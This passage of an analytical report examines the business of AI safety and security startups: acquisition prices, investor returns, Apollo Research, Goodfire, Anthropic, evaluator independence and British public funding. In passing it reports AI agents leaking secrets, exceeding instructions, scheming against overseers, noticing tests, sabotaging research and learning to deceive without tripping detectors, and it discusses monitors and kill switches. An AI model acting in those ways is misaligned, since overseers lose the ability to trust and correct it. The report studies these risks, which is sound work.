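| Entro | SailPoint | 2026 | No figure | $200 million* | No figure |
| Fiddler | CrowdStrike | 2026 | More than $30 million | $400 million* | 8 years |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | 2026 | At least $14 million | $95 million* | No figure |
| Zenity | F5 | 2026 | $185 million | About $700 million | 5 years |

(* A press or analyst estimate, not the buyer's own figure.)

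The Wall Street Journal reported the prices for Fiddler and Dreadnode, and the price for Entro comes from Deutscher (2026), in *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*. The price for Protect AI is the least certain, because it comes from Zacks, an investment research site. The amounts raised by Fiddler and Dreadnode are single funding rounds listed in New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, so both companies may have raised much more in total.

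Even the Zenity price is in dispute. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) puts it at $750 million in cash and $150 million in shares. F5's own figure is safer to use because a listed company is accountable to its shareholders for what it announces. F5 expects to complete the sale by April 2027 if regulators approve.

Several other startups found buyers at undisclosed prices. Cisco announced in June 2026 that it would buy WideField Security, soon after acquiring Galileo and Astrix Security (Kovar, 2026, *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap*). In August, Fortinet bought Virtue AI (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*), and the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance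 Platform*).

A table of sales makes the field look better than it is, because it omits every startup that failed or is still looking for a buyer. Some of the undisclosed prices may also be low, as undisclosed prices often were in cleantech.

### What Zenity's investors would earn

Zenity's seed round in 2021 valued the company at $15 million. Suppose an investor paid $3 million for 20 percent of it, and later rounds cut that stake by half, to 10 percent. At F5's price, the investor would receive

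0.10 × $700 million = $70 million,

or 23 times the investment. Over five years this is a return of about 88 percent a year. Globes estimates that Vertex, the largest outside shareholder with about 15 percent, will make 20 to 30 times its seed investment, so the assumed dilution is reasonable.

Later investors would also profit, but by a smaller multiple. Zenity raised $125 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. If that valuation included the new money, the August investors bought a quarter of the company. That stake would be worth $175 million at F5's price, a gain of 40 percent in about four months.

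The founders together own 20 percent. If employees own another 10 percent, the investors together would receive $490 million for the $185 million they put in, or 2.6 times their money. That is a good result but far below 23 times, because two thirds of the money went in just before the sale.

A $10 million Series A round that ends as a 12 percent stake returns tenfold only if the company sells for about $830 million, and no sale in the table reaches that price. Twelve percent may be too low for startups that sell early, since they go through fewer funding rounds. With a 20 percent stake, the company would need to sell for $500 million, which only Zenity and, if the estimate is right, Protect AI did.

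AI security has therefore produced many good exits but no known sale on the scale of Nest's. This suits small early investments better than large ones. AIR Security, which sells a firewall for AI agents, launched publicly in September 2026 with $50 million (Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). If its investors own 25 percent of the company when it is sold, the sale price would have to be $2 billion for them to get back ten times their money. That is almost three times what F5 is paying for Zenity.

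### How the field differs from cleantech

Zenity raised more than the $94 million that the average non-digital clean energy company raised after its Series A round, according to van den Heuvel and Popp. But it had raised only about $60 million before August 2026, when it already had large customers and fast-growing revenue. CalypsoAI and Promptfoo raised much less, and even Zenity's total is only about a fifth of what Solyndra's shareholders invested.

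**Early evidence of demand.** Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that two years after the company was founded, 130,000 developers used its testing software each month, as did teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. An energy startup could spend two years preparing to build its first plant. Many of these developers may have paid nothing, since Promptfoo's software is open source, but investors could at least see that people wanted it.

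Investors in AI security startups can see quickly whether a product sells, but they learn much more slowly whether it protects its users, so a mediocre product could sell well for years. Engineers can measure a solar panel's output, as DOE did with Abound's. A customer who watches a filter stop 100 known attacks still cannot measure how it will handle an attack that nobody has tried.

The largest difference is the presence of acquirers. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) counts 37 cybersecurity mergers and acquisitions announced in October 2026 alone, though many had little to do with protecting AI. Another *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) calls the purchase of AI tools a theme that has defined much of the year.

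Established security companies have good reason to buy startups because they can sell a startup's product to far more customers than the startup could. Palo Alto Networks had about 75,000 customers when it completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*. Its customers were also asking about AI security, whereas oil and power companies had faced little pressure from their customers to adopt new technology.

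F5 is paying mostly for Zenity's expected growth. It expects Zenity to add $20 million to its revenue this fiscal year, which ends in September. If that revenue covers about six months, the price is more than 17 times Zenity's yearly revenue. F5 plans to borrow $500 million for the purchase and has cut its earnings forecast for the year by about 4 percent.

### Products that look alike

Many of these products overlap. AIR Security's firewall looks for malicious instructions and excessive permissions in the add-ons that agents use, and Zenity also looks for excessive permissions. CrowdStrike's own product and Zenity's both list the agents in a company's network. Dreadnode, CalypsoAI and Promptfoo all test AI systems with simulated attacks.

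If customers cannot tell which product works best, they may choose by price, as buyers of solar panels did. Software companies have some protection because serving one more customer costs them little, so a price cut does not force them to sell at a loss as Solyndra did. A customer that has connected a product to hundreds of agents will also hesitate to replace it.

Bundling is a bigger threat to startups than price cuts. A large security company can add a filter to a package its customers already buy, at little or no extra charge. F5 now combines discovery, testing and protection of AI systems in one platform. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects several kinds of AI security product to end up inside such platforms (Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*). A startup can still do well if a platform owner buys it, but its chances are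 worse once the main platforms have their own filters.

### AI developers as competitors and buyers

The companies that make AI models can also build protection into them. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo and integrate its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building agents. The terms were not public (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents*, 2026). Promptfoo had raised $18.4 million the previous July at a reported valuation of $86 million (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*). Anthropic bought a cybersecurity startup in October (Coker, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, 2026).

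This gives startups more possible buyers but also stronger competitors. A company that builds its agents on Frontier may see no need to pay another firm to test them. Developers also know their own models better than any outside firm does, and they can train a model to resist an attack instead of filtering it out afterwards.

Independent companies have two advantages. Many businesses use models from several developers and want one set of rules for all of them. The research firm Gartner advises these businesses to stay independent of any single model provider. F5, which had an obvious interest in this advice, quoted Gartner's report when it bought CalypsoAI. Customers may also distrust a developer's tests of its own models. Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the software open source and continue serving existing users, which may ease this worry.

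A startup can depend heavily on larger companies. Zenity's product, for example, enforces some of its rules through connections to the platforms on which agents run, so it can only do what each platform allows. A platform owner with a competing product could make those connections less useful. F5's and Zenity's products complement each other partly because F5 can block instructions in the network traffic itself.

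### When buyers have what they need

The largest companies have so far kept buying AI security startups, though a startup's chance of a sale could fall sharply after each of them has bought a product. F5 bought CalypsoAI, then SurePath AI, then Zenity, according to Security World Market's *F5 acquires SurePath AI and launches AI Security Platform*. Cisco bought three more startups after Robust Intelligence. Palo Alto Networks made another AI security acquisition in September 2026, more than a year after completing the Protect AI deal, according to an earlier roundup by Coker.

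But F5 bought something different each time. CalypsoAI sold tests and filters for AI models, while Zenity's main business is controlling agents. A new startup with a better filter would probably interest F5 less now than in 2025. Companies will keep buying AI security startups as long as AI keeps creating security problems that their existing products do not solve.

The number of startups matters as much to investors' returns as the number of buyers. Suppose investors put $40 million into every startup in the field and own all the shares. Established companies then buy ten of the startups for $200 million each, and the rest become worthless. With 30 startups, investors spend $1.2 billion and get back $2 billion. With 60, they spend $2.4 billion and lose $400 million, even if the technology is just as good.

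The buyers are also merging with each other. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy the network security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion, which would reduce two potential acquirers to one. Buyers might also have to stop acquiring startups for financial reasons. Zenity's sale depends partly on a loan, and CrowdStrike is paying for Fiddler and Dreadnode partly in its own shares. A fall in share prices or a credit crisis would therefore reduce the number of exits just when startups found it hardest to raise money elsewhere, as happened to cleantech companies in 2008.

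### Does commercial success make AI safer?

Many safety researchers worry most about catastrophes, such as an advanced AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. AI security companies earn their money by protecting customers from smaller problems, such as leaked data and agents that delete the wrong files.

The optimistic view is that the same tools help with both security and safety. A system that blocks an agent's forbidden action works whether the agent is obeying a hidden instruction or pursuing a goal of its own. CrowdStrike's new AI Kill Switch lets people shut down an agent and stop it from restarting. It runs outside the model, so Kurtz argues that an agent "can't argue with it, rewrite it, or wait it out". Jailbreak tests are directly relevant to misuse, since a person who wants dangerous help from a model often has to get past its rules first.

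Commercial success also pays for researchers and builds practical experience. Zenity has more than 30 threat researchers, who help lead work on a public list of the ten main security risks for AI agents. Grants alone probably wouldn't put monitoring software into so many large companies. If agents begin to behave dangerously, those companies will already have records of what the agents did and some practice in stopping them.

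Skeptics can reply that the tools are weakest against the most dangerous systems. Rules catch only behavior that somebody has thought to forbid, so a capable, deceptive agent could look for harmful actions the rules allow. CrowdStrike's switch works only if an administrator notices the problem and acts in time. The software also protects companies that use AI, but the most advanced models run first inside the companies that develop them.

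Better control may also lead companies to take more risk. Kurtz makes this a selling point. He argued, as Otto reported in November, that companies will use more agents if they are sure they can stop them. Suppose a product cuts the chance that each agent causes a serious accident by 60 percent, and customers respond by running three times as many agents. The expected number of accidents changes by a factor of

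0.4 × 3 = 1.2,

so it rises by 20 percent. If the product does nothing about deceptive agents, the expected number of accidents they cause triples. Customers would still gain from the extra work the agents do, and they might be right to accept more accidents of the ordinary kind. But nobody has measured how much these products reduce accidents or how many more agents companies run because of them.

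The optimists have the better case on misuse and everyday failures, where the products address the problem directly and customers will notice if a product fails. The skeptics are more convincing about loss of control, because a company will pay to protect its own data but has much less reason to pay to reduce a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Clean energy companies had the same difficulty without a carbon price, since the buyer of a solar panel paid for cleaner air that everyone would breathe.

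## Companies built on alignment, interpretability and evaluation research

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability startup in San Francisco. The price would have been at least seven times what F5 is paying for Zenity, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Investors in companies that do safety research can hope for a large exit, but it is less clear who will pay for the research in the meantime and whether it will still serve safety once somebody does.

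### Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times.

Goodfire sells a platform that lets researchers look inside a neural network, find the parts responsible for a behavior and change them. According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company used these methods to guide a language model's training and halved how often the model made things up. Goodfire also examined a biological model built by Prima Mente and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its other partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research center. Much of the demand for interpretability may therefore come from scientists who want to know what a model has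 learned, rather than from people worried about dangerous AI.

Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Anthropic was one of the investors. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If the valuation included the new money, the February investors bought 12 percent of the company. At a $5 billion valuation less than a year later, their stake would have been worth $600 million, four times what they paid. At that valuation, the Series A investors would have needed a 10 percent stake to get back ten times their money.

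Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays the report that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. This could mean more valuable to the world or to its shareholders. The refusal kept Goodfire available to OpenAI's competitors.

Goodfire gave no revenue figure when it announced the February round. F5 is paying more than 17 times Zenity's yearly revenue. At that ratio, a valuation of $1.25 billion would require about $74 million of revenue a year, and $5 billion would require almost $300 million. Goodfire works closely with a few selected customers, so it probably has to hire more researchers as it grows, unlike a company that sells the same software to thousands of customers.

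### Apollo Research's change of course

Apollo Research, based in London, tests AI models for scheming, or covertly working against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. It started in 2023 as a nonprofit project with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Britain's AI Safety Institute later hired it to develop tests for deception. By the end of 2024 it was also working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but its leaders still spent much of their time raising money. In an update that December, Apollo Research (2024) said it was still looking for donors who would commit recurring seven-figure sums.

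In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would find it hard to keep up. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It then raised a seed round of undisclosed size, led by the venture firm 50Y.

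Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join, so mission directors would still hold a third of the seats. Their seats give them information and a platform, but the other directors can outvote them.

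Apollo's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write code. One version blocks undesirable actions as they happen, and another lets a company study what its agents have done. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists the problems the monitors are meant to catch, from agents that leak secrets or exceed their instructions to agents that scheme against their overseers. Zenity's customers already pay for protection against agents that leak secrets or exceed their instructions, so Apollo has moved toward a market with known demand and strong competitors.

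Apollo Research also now prioritizes studying how scheming arises over testing today's models, because tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. The tests are also becoming harder to interpret. In October 2026, Apollo found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less often than earlier models, but it also remarked more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the result. The model nearly reached the maximum score on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. An evaluation company therefore has to keep replacing its tests as models improve, which costs money even when it has plenty of customers.

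### LMArena and Gray Swan

LMArena shows people answers from two unnamed AI models, asks which is better and ranks the models by the votes. It began as a public research project. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly triple its May 2025 valuation, according to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026). New Market Pitch sells reports on this market, so it has some incentive to make it look exciting.

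It also counts LMArena as an AI safety company, which is a loose use of the term. LMArena's success is better evidence of demand for model comparisons than for safety. Most of its voters reward answers they find helpful or pleasant. They would not notice a model hiding its real goals, and some might prefer a model that helped them with something dangerous.

Gray Swan sells software that attacks AI models and agents to find their weaknesses. It raised $40 million in May 2026. The company says every major AI developer uses its platform. If so, it already has the most important customers in its field, and further growth has to come from larger contracts or from ordinary businesses.

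| Organization | Main work | Legal form | Latest known funding | Customers and partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodfire | Tools for inspecting and changing models | Company | $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation | OpenAI, Microsoft, Mayo Clinic, Arc Institute |
| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming, and monitoring of coding agents | Public benefit corporation | Seed round, size undisclosed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
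| LMArena | Rankings of models by users' votes | Company | $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation | Model developers |
| Gray Swan | Simulated attacks on models and agents | Company | $40 million | Major AI developers |
| Transluce | Evaluations and open research tools | Nonprofit | Sells no shares | OpenAI, in an unpaid pilot |

### Specialist investors and foundations

Several of Apollo's investors specialize in AI safety or have a particular interest in it. One is the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF), founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. SAIF has also backed Lucid Computing, which verifies the location of AI chips, and the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents. Juniper Ventures invested in both Apollo and Goodfire. Halcyon combines a nonprofit that makes grants with a fund that buys shares.

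In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston describes backers of safety startups as "chasing returns", with wider adoption of AI as a side effect, and does not ask them to accept lower returns for the sake of safety. This makes it easier to raise money but limits what the fund can add, because a startup that offers ordinary venture returns may get backing from an ordinary venture fund anyway. A specialist fund makes the most difference when it invests earlier than others would, or when its partners can recognize good research that other investors cannot judge.

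Apollo still expects philanthropy to support its governance work and some of its research, while Watcher needs paying customers. This division is sensible because foundations can fund work that will never earn money, and advice to governments about losing control of AI benefits people who will never buy anything from Apollo.

Grant money is much scarcer than venture capital. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major donor to AI safety, distributed $34 million in a 2025 grant round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research*. Goodfire raised more than four times as much in one round.

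A philanthropist who buys shares may also get some of the money back. Suppose a foundation invests $10 million in safety startups, recovers 70 cents on the dollar, as early-stage cleantech investors did in the Cambridge Associates figures, and reinvests what it recovers. If it keeps doing this, it eventually finances

$10 million ÷ (1 − 0.70) = $33 million

of work, compared with $10 million if it makes grants. With ten years between investment and exit, though, the total after one reinvestment is only $17 million. For anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, that is too slow. The comparison also assumes that the companies do work as useful as the nonprofits would have done.

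### Laws as a source of demand

Van den Heuvel and Popp thought that cleantech companies had lacked demand and that a price on carbon could have supplied it. A carbon tax charges for every ton, so a company that halves its emissions also halves its bill. No AI law works this way. Most AI laws require developers to produce documents, which costs about the same however dangerous the model is.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they do not have to hire any. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. The law may help evaluators a little, since a developer might be embarrassed to disclose that it used none, but it mostly creates work for the developers' own lawyers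 and safety staff.

Of the laws in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to creating paying customers for evaluation companies. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. The code commits signatories to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found.

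Suppose a developer has revenue of $30 billion, so the largest possible fine is $900 million. If an outside evaluation lowers the chance of that fine by one percentage point, it saves the developer $9 million on average and is worth buying for $5 million. But few companies build models this advanced. If ten of them each buy one evaluation a year at that price, annual sales total $50 million. That is less than the revenue Goodfire alone would need to justify its February valuation at the multiple of revenue F5 is paying for Zenity.

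A law that requires evaluations also has to distinguish thorough ones from cheap ones, or developers will buy the cheapest. AVERI, an auditing organization that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Common levels could help evaluators in some of the ways drug regulators' standards help biotechnology, because customers would know exactly what they were paying for and investors would know which stage comes next.

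### Insurance and contract terms

An insurance premium can work more like a carbon price than a reporting duty can, because the premium can rise with the risk. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $300,000 to cover it. If monitoring software halves the chance of a loss and the insurer cuts the premium in proportion, the company saves $150,000 a year. It would be willing to pay up to that amount for the software, even if it had no interest in safety for its own sake.

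The insurer first has to know that the software halves the risk. Fire insurers have records of many fires, but insurers lack comparable records for AI agents, which are new and change every few months. Standards like those the AI Underwriting Company is developing could make up for some of the missing data. But if insurers adopt a standard without good evidence that it prevents losses, customers will pay for certificates that may not make their agents safer.

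Insurance also does little about catastrophes. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $10 million, the insurer's expected cost is only

$10 million ÷ 10,000 = $1,000,

so it has almost no reason to charge more for the system or demand that the owner make it safer. Most of the harm falls on people outside the contract. A law could make developers liable for it, but even then no developer could pay for a large enough disaster.

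Customers can create demand for audits by requiring them in contracts, even without a law. Many large companies buy software only from suppliers that have passed a security audit called SOC 2. Goodfire announced in May 2026 that it had passed one. Auditors and companies that sell compliance software make money from this requirement, although passing an audit does not prove that a supplier is secure. Buyers could also require independent evaluations of AI agents, but they would probably ask mainly about risks to themselves, such as leaked data.

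### Arguments for safety startups

Supporters of safety startups argue that investors have far more money than donors, and that paying customers can judge whether work is useful better than the researchers who want to do it. A successful company also trains people and makes some of its founders and employees rich enough to fund further work. Because venture investors expect most of their companies to fail, they may back strange research ideas that a cautious foundation would reject. Not all supporters expect the market to solve the whole problem.

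Ralston also draws historical comparisons with aviation and cybersecurity. Five billion passengers board planes each year with little fear, because decades of work made flying safe. Cybersecurity has become a $300 billion industry, and the internet economy depends on it. Both examples support the claim that safety and growth can go together, but they are weaker support for relying on profit. Airlines must meet safety standards, and government investigators study their crashes, while a company that buys cybersecurity is mainly protecting itself.

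He accepts that companies seeking profit are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including "existential threats from misaligned systems", and wants public investment and international cooperation for those. But his fund has invested in Apollo, whose purpose is to reduce that kind of risk. The investment fits his view if Apollo earns its money from monitoring coding agents and uses some of the income, data and expertise for research on scheming. Whether it does so depends on how much of its effort Apollo devotes to work its customers did not ask for.

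Customers are poor judges of whether a test for scheming works, because a model that hides its intentions well enough to fool the evaluator will probably fool them too.

### Dependence on the developers being tested

Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so evaluators' largest customers are often the companies they are supposed to check. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had paid some outside testers and that payment did not depend on what they found. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but testers may still hope to be hired again. An evaluator that earns equal amounts from four developers would lose a quarter of its revenue if it offended one and lost its business, while a security company with a thousand similar customers would lose 0.1 percent.

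For outside evaluators, access can matter as much as payment. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups: Apollo, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

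Transluce is a useful comparison because, as a nonprofit, it takes no money from OpenAI for its work there but still depends on the company for access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the six-week visit. OpenAI pays for computing, approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say publicly what OpenAI refused, and it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

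Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs of subversion in training, testing and internal use. By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another group, Nightingale, said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

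Becoming a for-profit company with private investors has not silenced Apollo, which publicly criticized OpenAI, one of its most important partners, in the middle of a project. But the dispute also shows that OpenAI could narrow the work and Apollo could do little except complain. A legal right of access would help more here than a different source of funding.

Goodfire's part in the program shows that checking a developer can be hard to distinguish from working for it. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be very useful, but an outsider deciding whether to trust OpenAI's models would learn more from a report that OpenAI did not commission for its own use.

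Evaluators can also use technical means to limit a developer's influence. In one recent project, Google DeepMind let an outside group test a model without showing Google DeepMind the test questions, according to MINT Research. Such methods prevent a developer from training a model to pass the test, but they don't change who pays for it.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* raises the more basic objection that evaluations by groups such as Apollo, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute mainly help the companies being evaluated. A developer can point to an outside test when it releases a model, even if the test was narrow and could not have stopped the release. The objection is strongest when the results have no consequences. It is weaker if a bad result can delay a model or if a regulator or insurer acts on it, because the developer is then paying for a real check as well as reassurance.

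### Safety research that improves capabilities

Developers will pay more for research that makes their models better than for research that only makes them safer. Goodfire's work on reducing false statements does both, because a model that makes fewer things up is a better product and is less likely to mislead someone. The company also wants to use interpretability to control what models learn during training.

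Using interpretability to train models could make AI easier to align, but it could also weaken the methods Goodfire depends on. If researchers find an internal signal that appears when a model is being deceptive and train the model to produce it less often, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive without producing the signal. In the second case, the researchers would lose their detector. Goodfire can check for this by keeping some detectors out of training, but a customer that wants better scores quickly may see little point in doing so.

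Investors' incentives also favor capabilities work. If Goodfire can earn $20 million a year from interpretability for safety and $200 million from helping companies train better models, investors who bought in at a $1.25 billion valuation will prefer the second. Most of the company's researchers could end up working on capabilities even if its managers' views on safety had not changed.

Supporters of safety startups reply that thousands of people already work on capabilities, so a small company will hardly speed up progress there, but it may contribute a lot to safety, which is a much smaller field. This argument is good for a typical startup but less convincing for one that discovers a much better way to train models, which is also the kind of success that would make its investors rich.

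### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is the largest company whose founders justified it on grounds of safety, though it is not an AI safety company in the narrow sense. Private investors have financed it heavily. By early 2026 it was valued at $380 billion, and its yearly revenue was growing from $14 billion to $19 billion, according to Longterm Wiki.

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is probably coming whether or not the company builds it, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. Leading developers can study the most advanced models directly and influence competitors and governments. Staying in the lead takes a lot of money, so Anthropic has to sell good models, and the better they are, the more it can raise.

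Anthropic's early financing shows how a safety-minded investor can gain from backing an AI company. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype and the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led its $124 million Series A in 2021. Very few investments do as well, but a single success on this scale could fund more safety research than many years of ordinary grants.

Anthropic tried to protect its mission through its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members own no shares in it can choose a majority of its directors. The trust therefore has much more power than Apollo's mission directors. But if the trustees slowed the company down for long, they would also make it harder for Anthropic to raise the money it needs to remain a leader, and the company's influence is supposed to depend on its being a leader.

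In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to the statement, Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so their reasons probably differed.

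The February decision is strong evidence for the critics. A promise to stop regardless of what competitors do is hardest to keep when the competition is closest, and Anthropic gave it up at that point. The company can answer that a pause by one developer would only let others overtake it. That may be true, but the same argument applied when Anthropic made the promise.

The record on influence is more favorable. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman responded with a similar pledge for OpenAI. A small nonprofit probably could not have prompted that. But OpenAI's first agreements gave evaluators much less access than Altman had promised, so the influence was limited. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has also postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027.

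The net effect depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which is very hard to measure. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10 percent without the company. If its research and example cut that risk by a tenth, but the extra competition raises it by a tenth, the result is

10% × 0.9 × 1.1 = 9.9%,

or almost no change. Small differences in either guess would make Anthropic look clearly good or clearly harmful. Its investors' returns cannot settle the question, because they would be just as high if the company had made the race more dangerous.

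## Public money for AI safety companies: loans, grants and purchase commitments

Governments can pay for safety work that customers and private investors will not finance. Britain does so with research grants, purchases of shares and contracts for new products. The United States has a much larger lending program for technology that matters to national security, but its loans suit factories better than research companies.

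### British grants

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs a grant program called the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages about £450,000 per project.

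Some of this money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so AI developers may have some influence over which research on controlling their models gets money. Expert reviewers and a moderation board also assess the full proposals, which limits that influence.

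Companies can apply for the grants, subject to extra terms. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, and winners may also get free computing and investment from private funders. But the three projects the institute described when announcing the winners came from universities and a nonprofit. The nonprofit, LawZero, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Such research may never become a product, so a grant suits it better than an investment.

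A company could not safely plan around this program, for example by hiring researchers in the hope of a second grant. In February the AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer. It has since written on the website of *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, but only to universities and nonprofits (*Grants*). A separate £11 million fund is for AI assurance, meaning ways to test AI systems and show that they work as promised. The government announced it in September 2025, and MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reported that applications would open the following spring. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), last updated in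 July, describes the fund as active but lists no awards.

### British share purchases and contracts

The British government also owns a venture fund, Sovereign AI, with more than £600 million. It typically buys £1 million to £10 million of shares in a young company, and "Trust, Safety & Assurance" is one of its six priority sectors. Its recent investments include the chip designers OLIX and Fractile and the defense company Agon.

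The fund does not publish how much it invests in each company because it regards the figures as commercially sensitive (UK government, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, 2026). Private funds do the same, but their investors see the accounts. When asked how taxpayers would know whether they were getting value for money, a minister said the government would evaluate the fund against its strategic objectives (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026), although an investment could meet those objectives and still lose money.

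In August 2026 Sovereign AI also began offering contracts, worth up to £100 million in total, to startups with a working prototype but no established customers. One of the first four competitions for these contracts is for managing the risks of AI agents. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks for a method that security chiefs can use to decide whether an agent is safe enough for a given job, or for controls that make agents less risky. Winners keep their intellectual property and can sell the product to others. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, they can also get some of the money in advance, because small companies often lack the cash reserves that public contracts require.

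Britain has made an advance market commitment for AI chips, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist commercially if it meets a technical specification. The government set aside £150 million for new chips that run AI models faster or more efficiently than existing ones, and another £18 million for research on hardware security. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, published by the UK government, adds that AI hardware companies can get financing from UK Export Finance, the state export credit agency. A maker of secure chips might qualify because it exports, but not because it works on safety.

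Speaking for the government in March 2026, Baroness Lloyd told Parliament how it supports AI safety startups. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), listed Sovereign AI, a new center for AI measurement, and a program that lets companies test AI products under supervision, but no loans.

### American programs

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research program, which gave energy startups the early grants that Howell studied, also covers software and computing. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that the CIA helped found in 1999, buys stakes in companies whose products intelligence agencies could use. Neither program is specifically for AI safety, so their total spending doesn't show how much safety companies receive. AI security companies probably fit both programs more easily than companies that study scheming, because government agencies need to protect their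 own systems.

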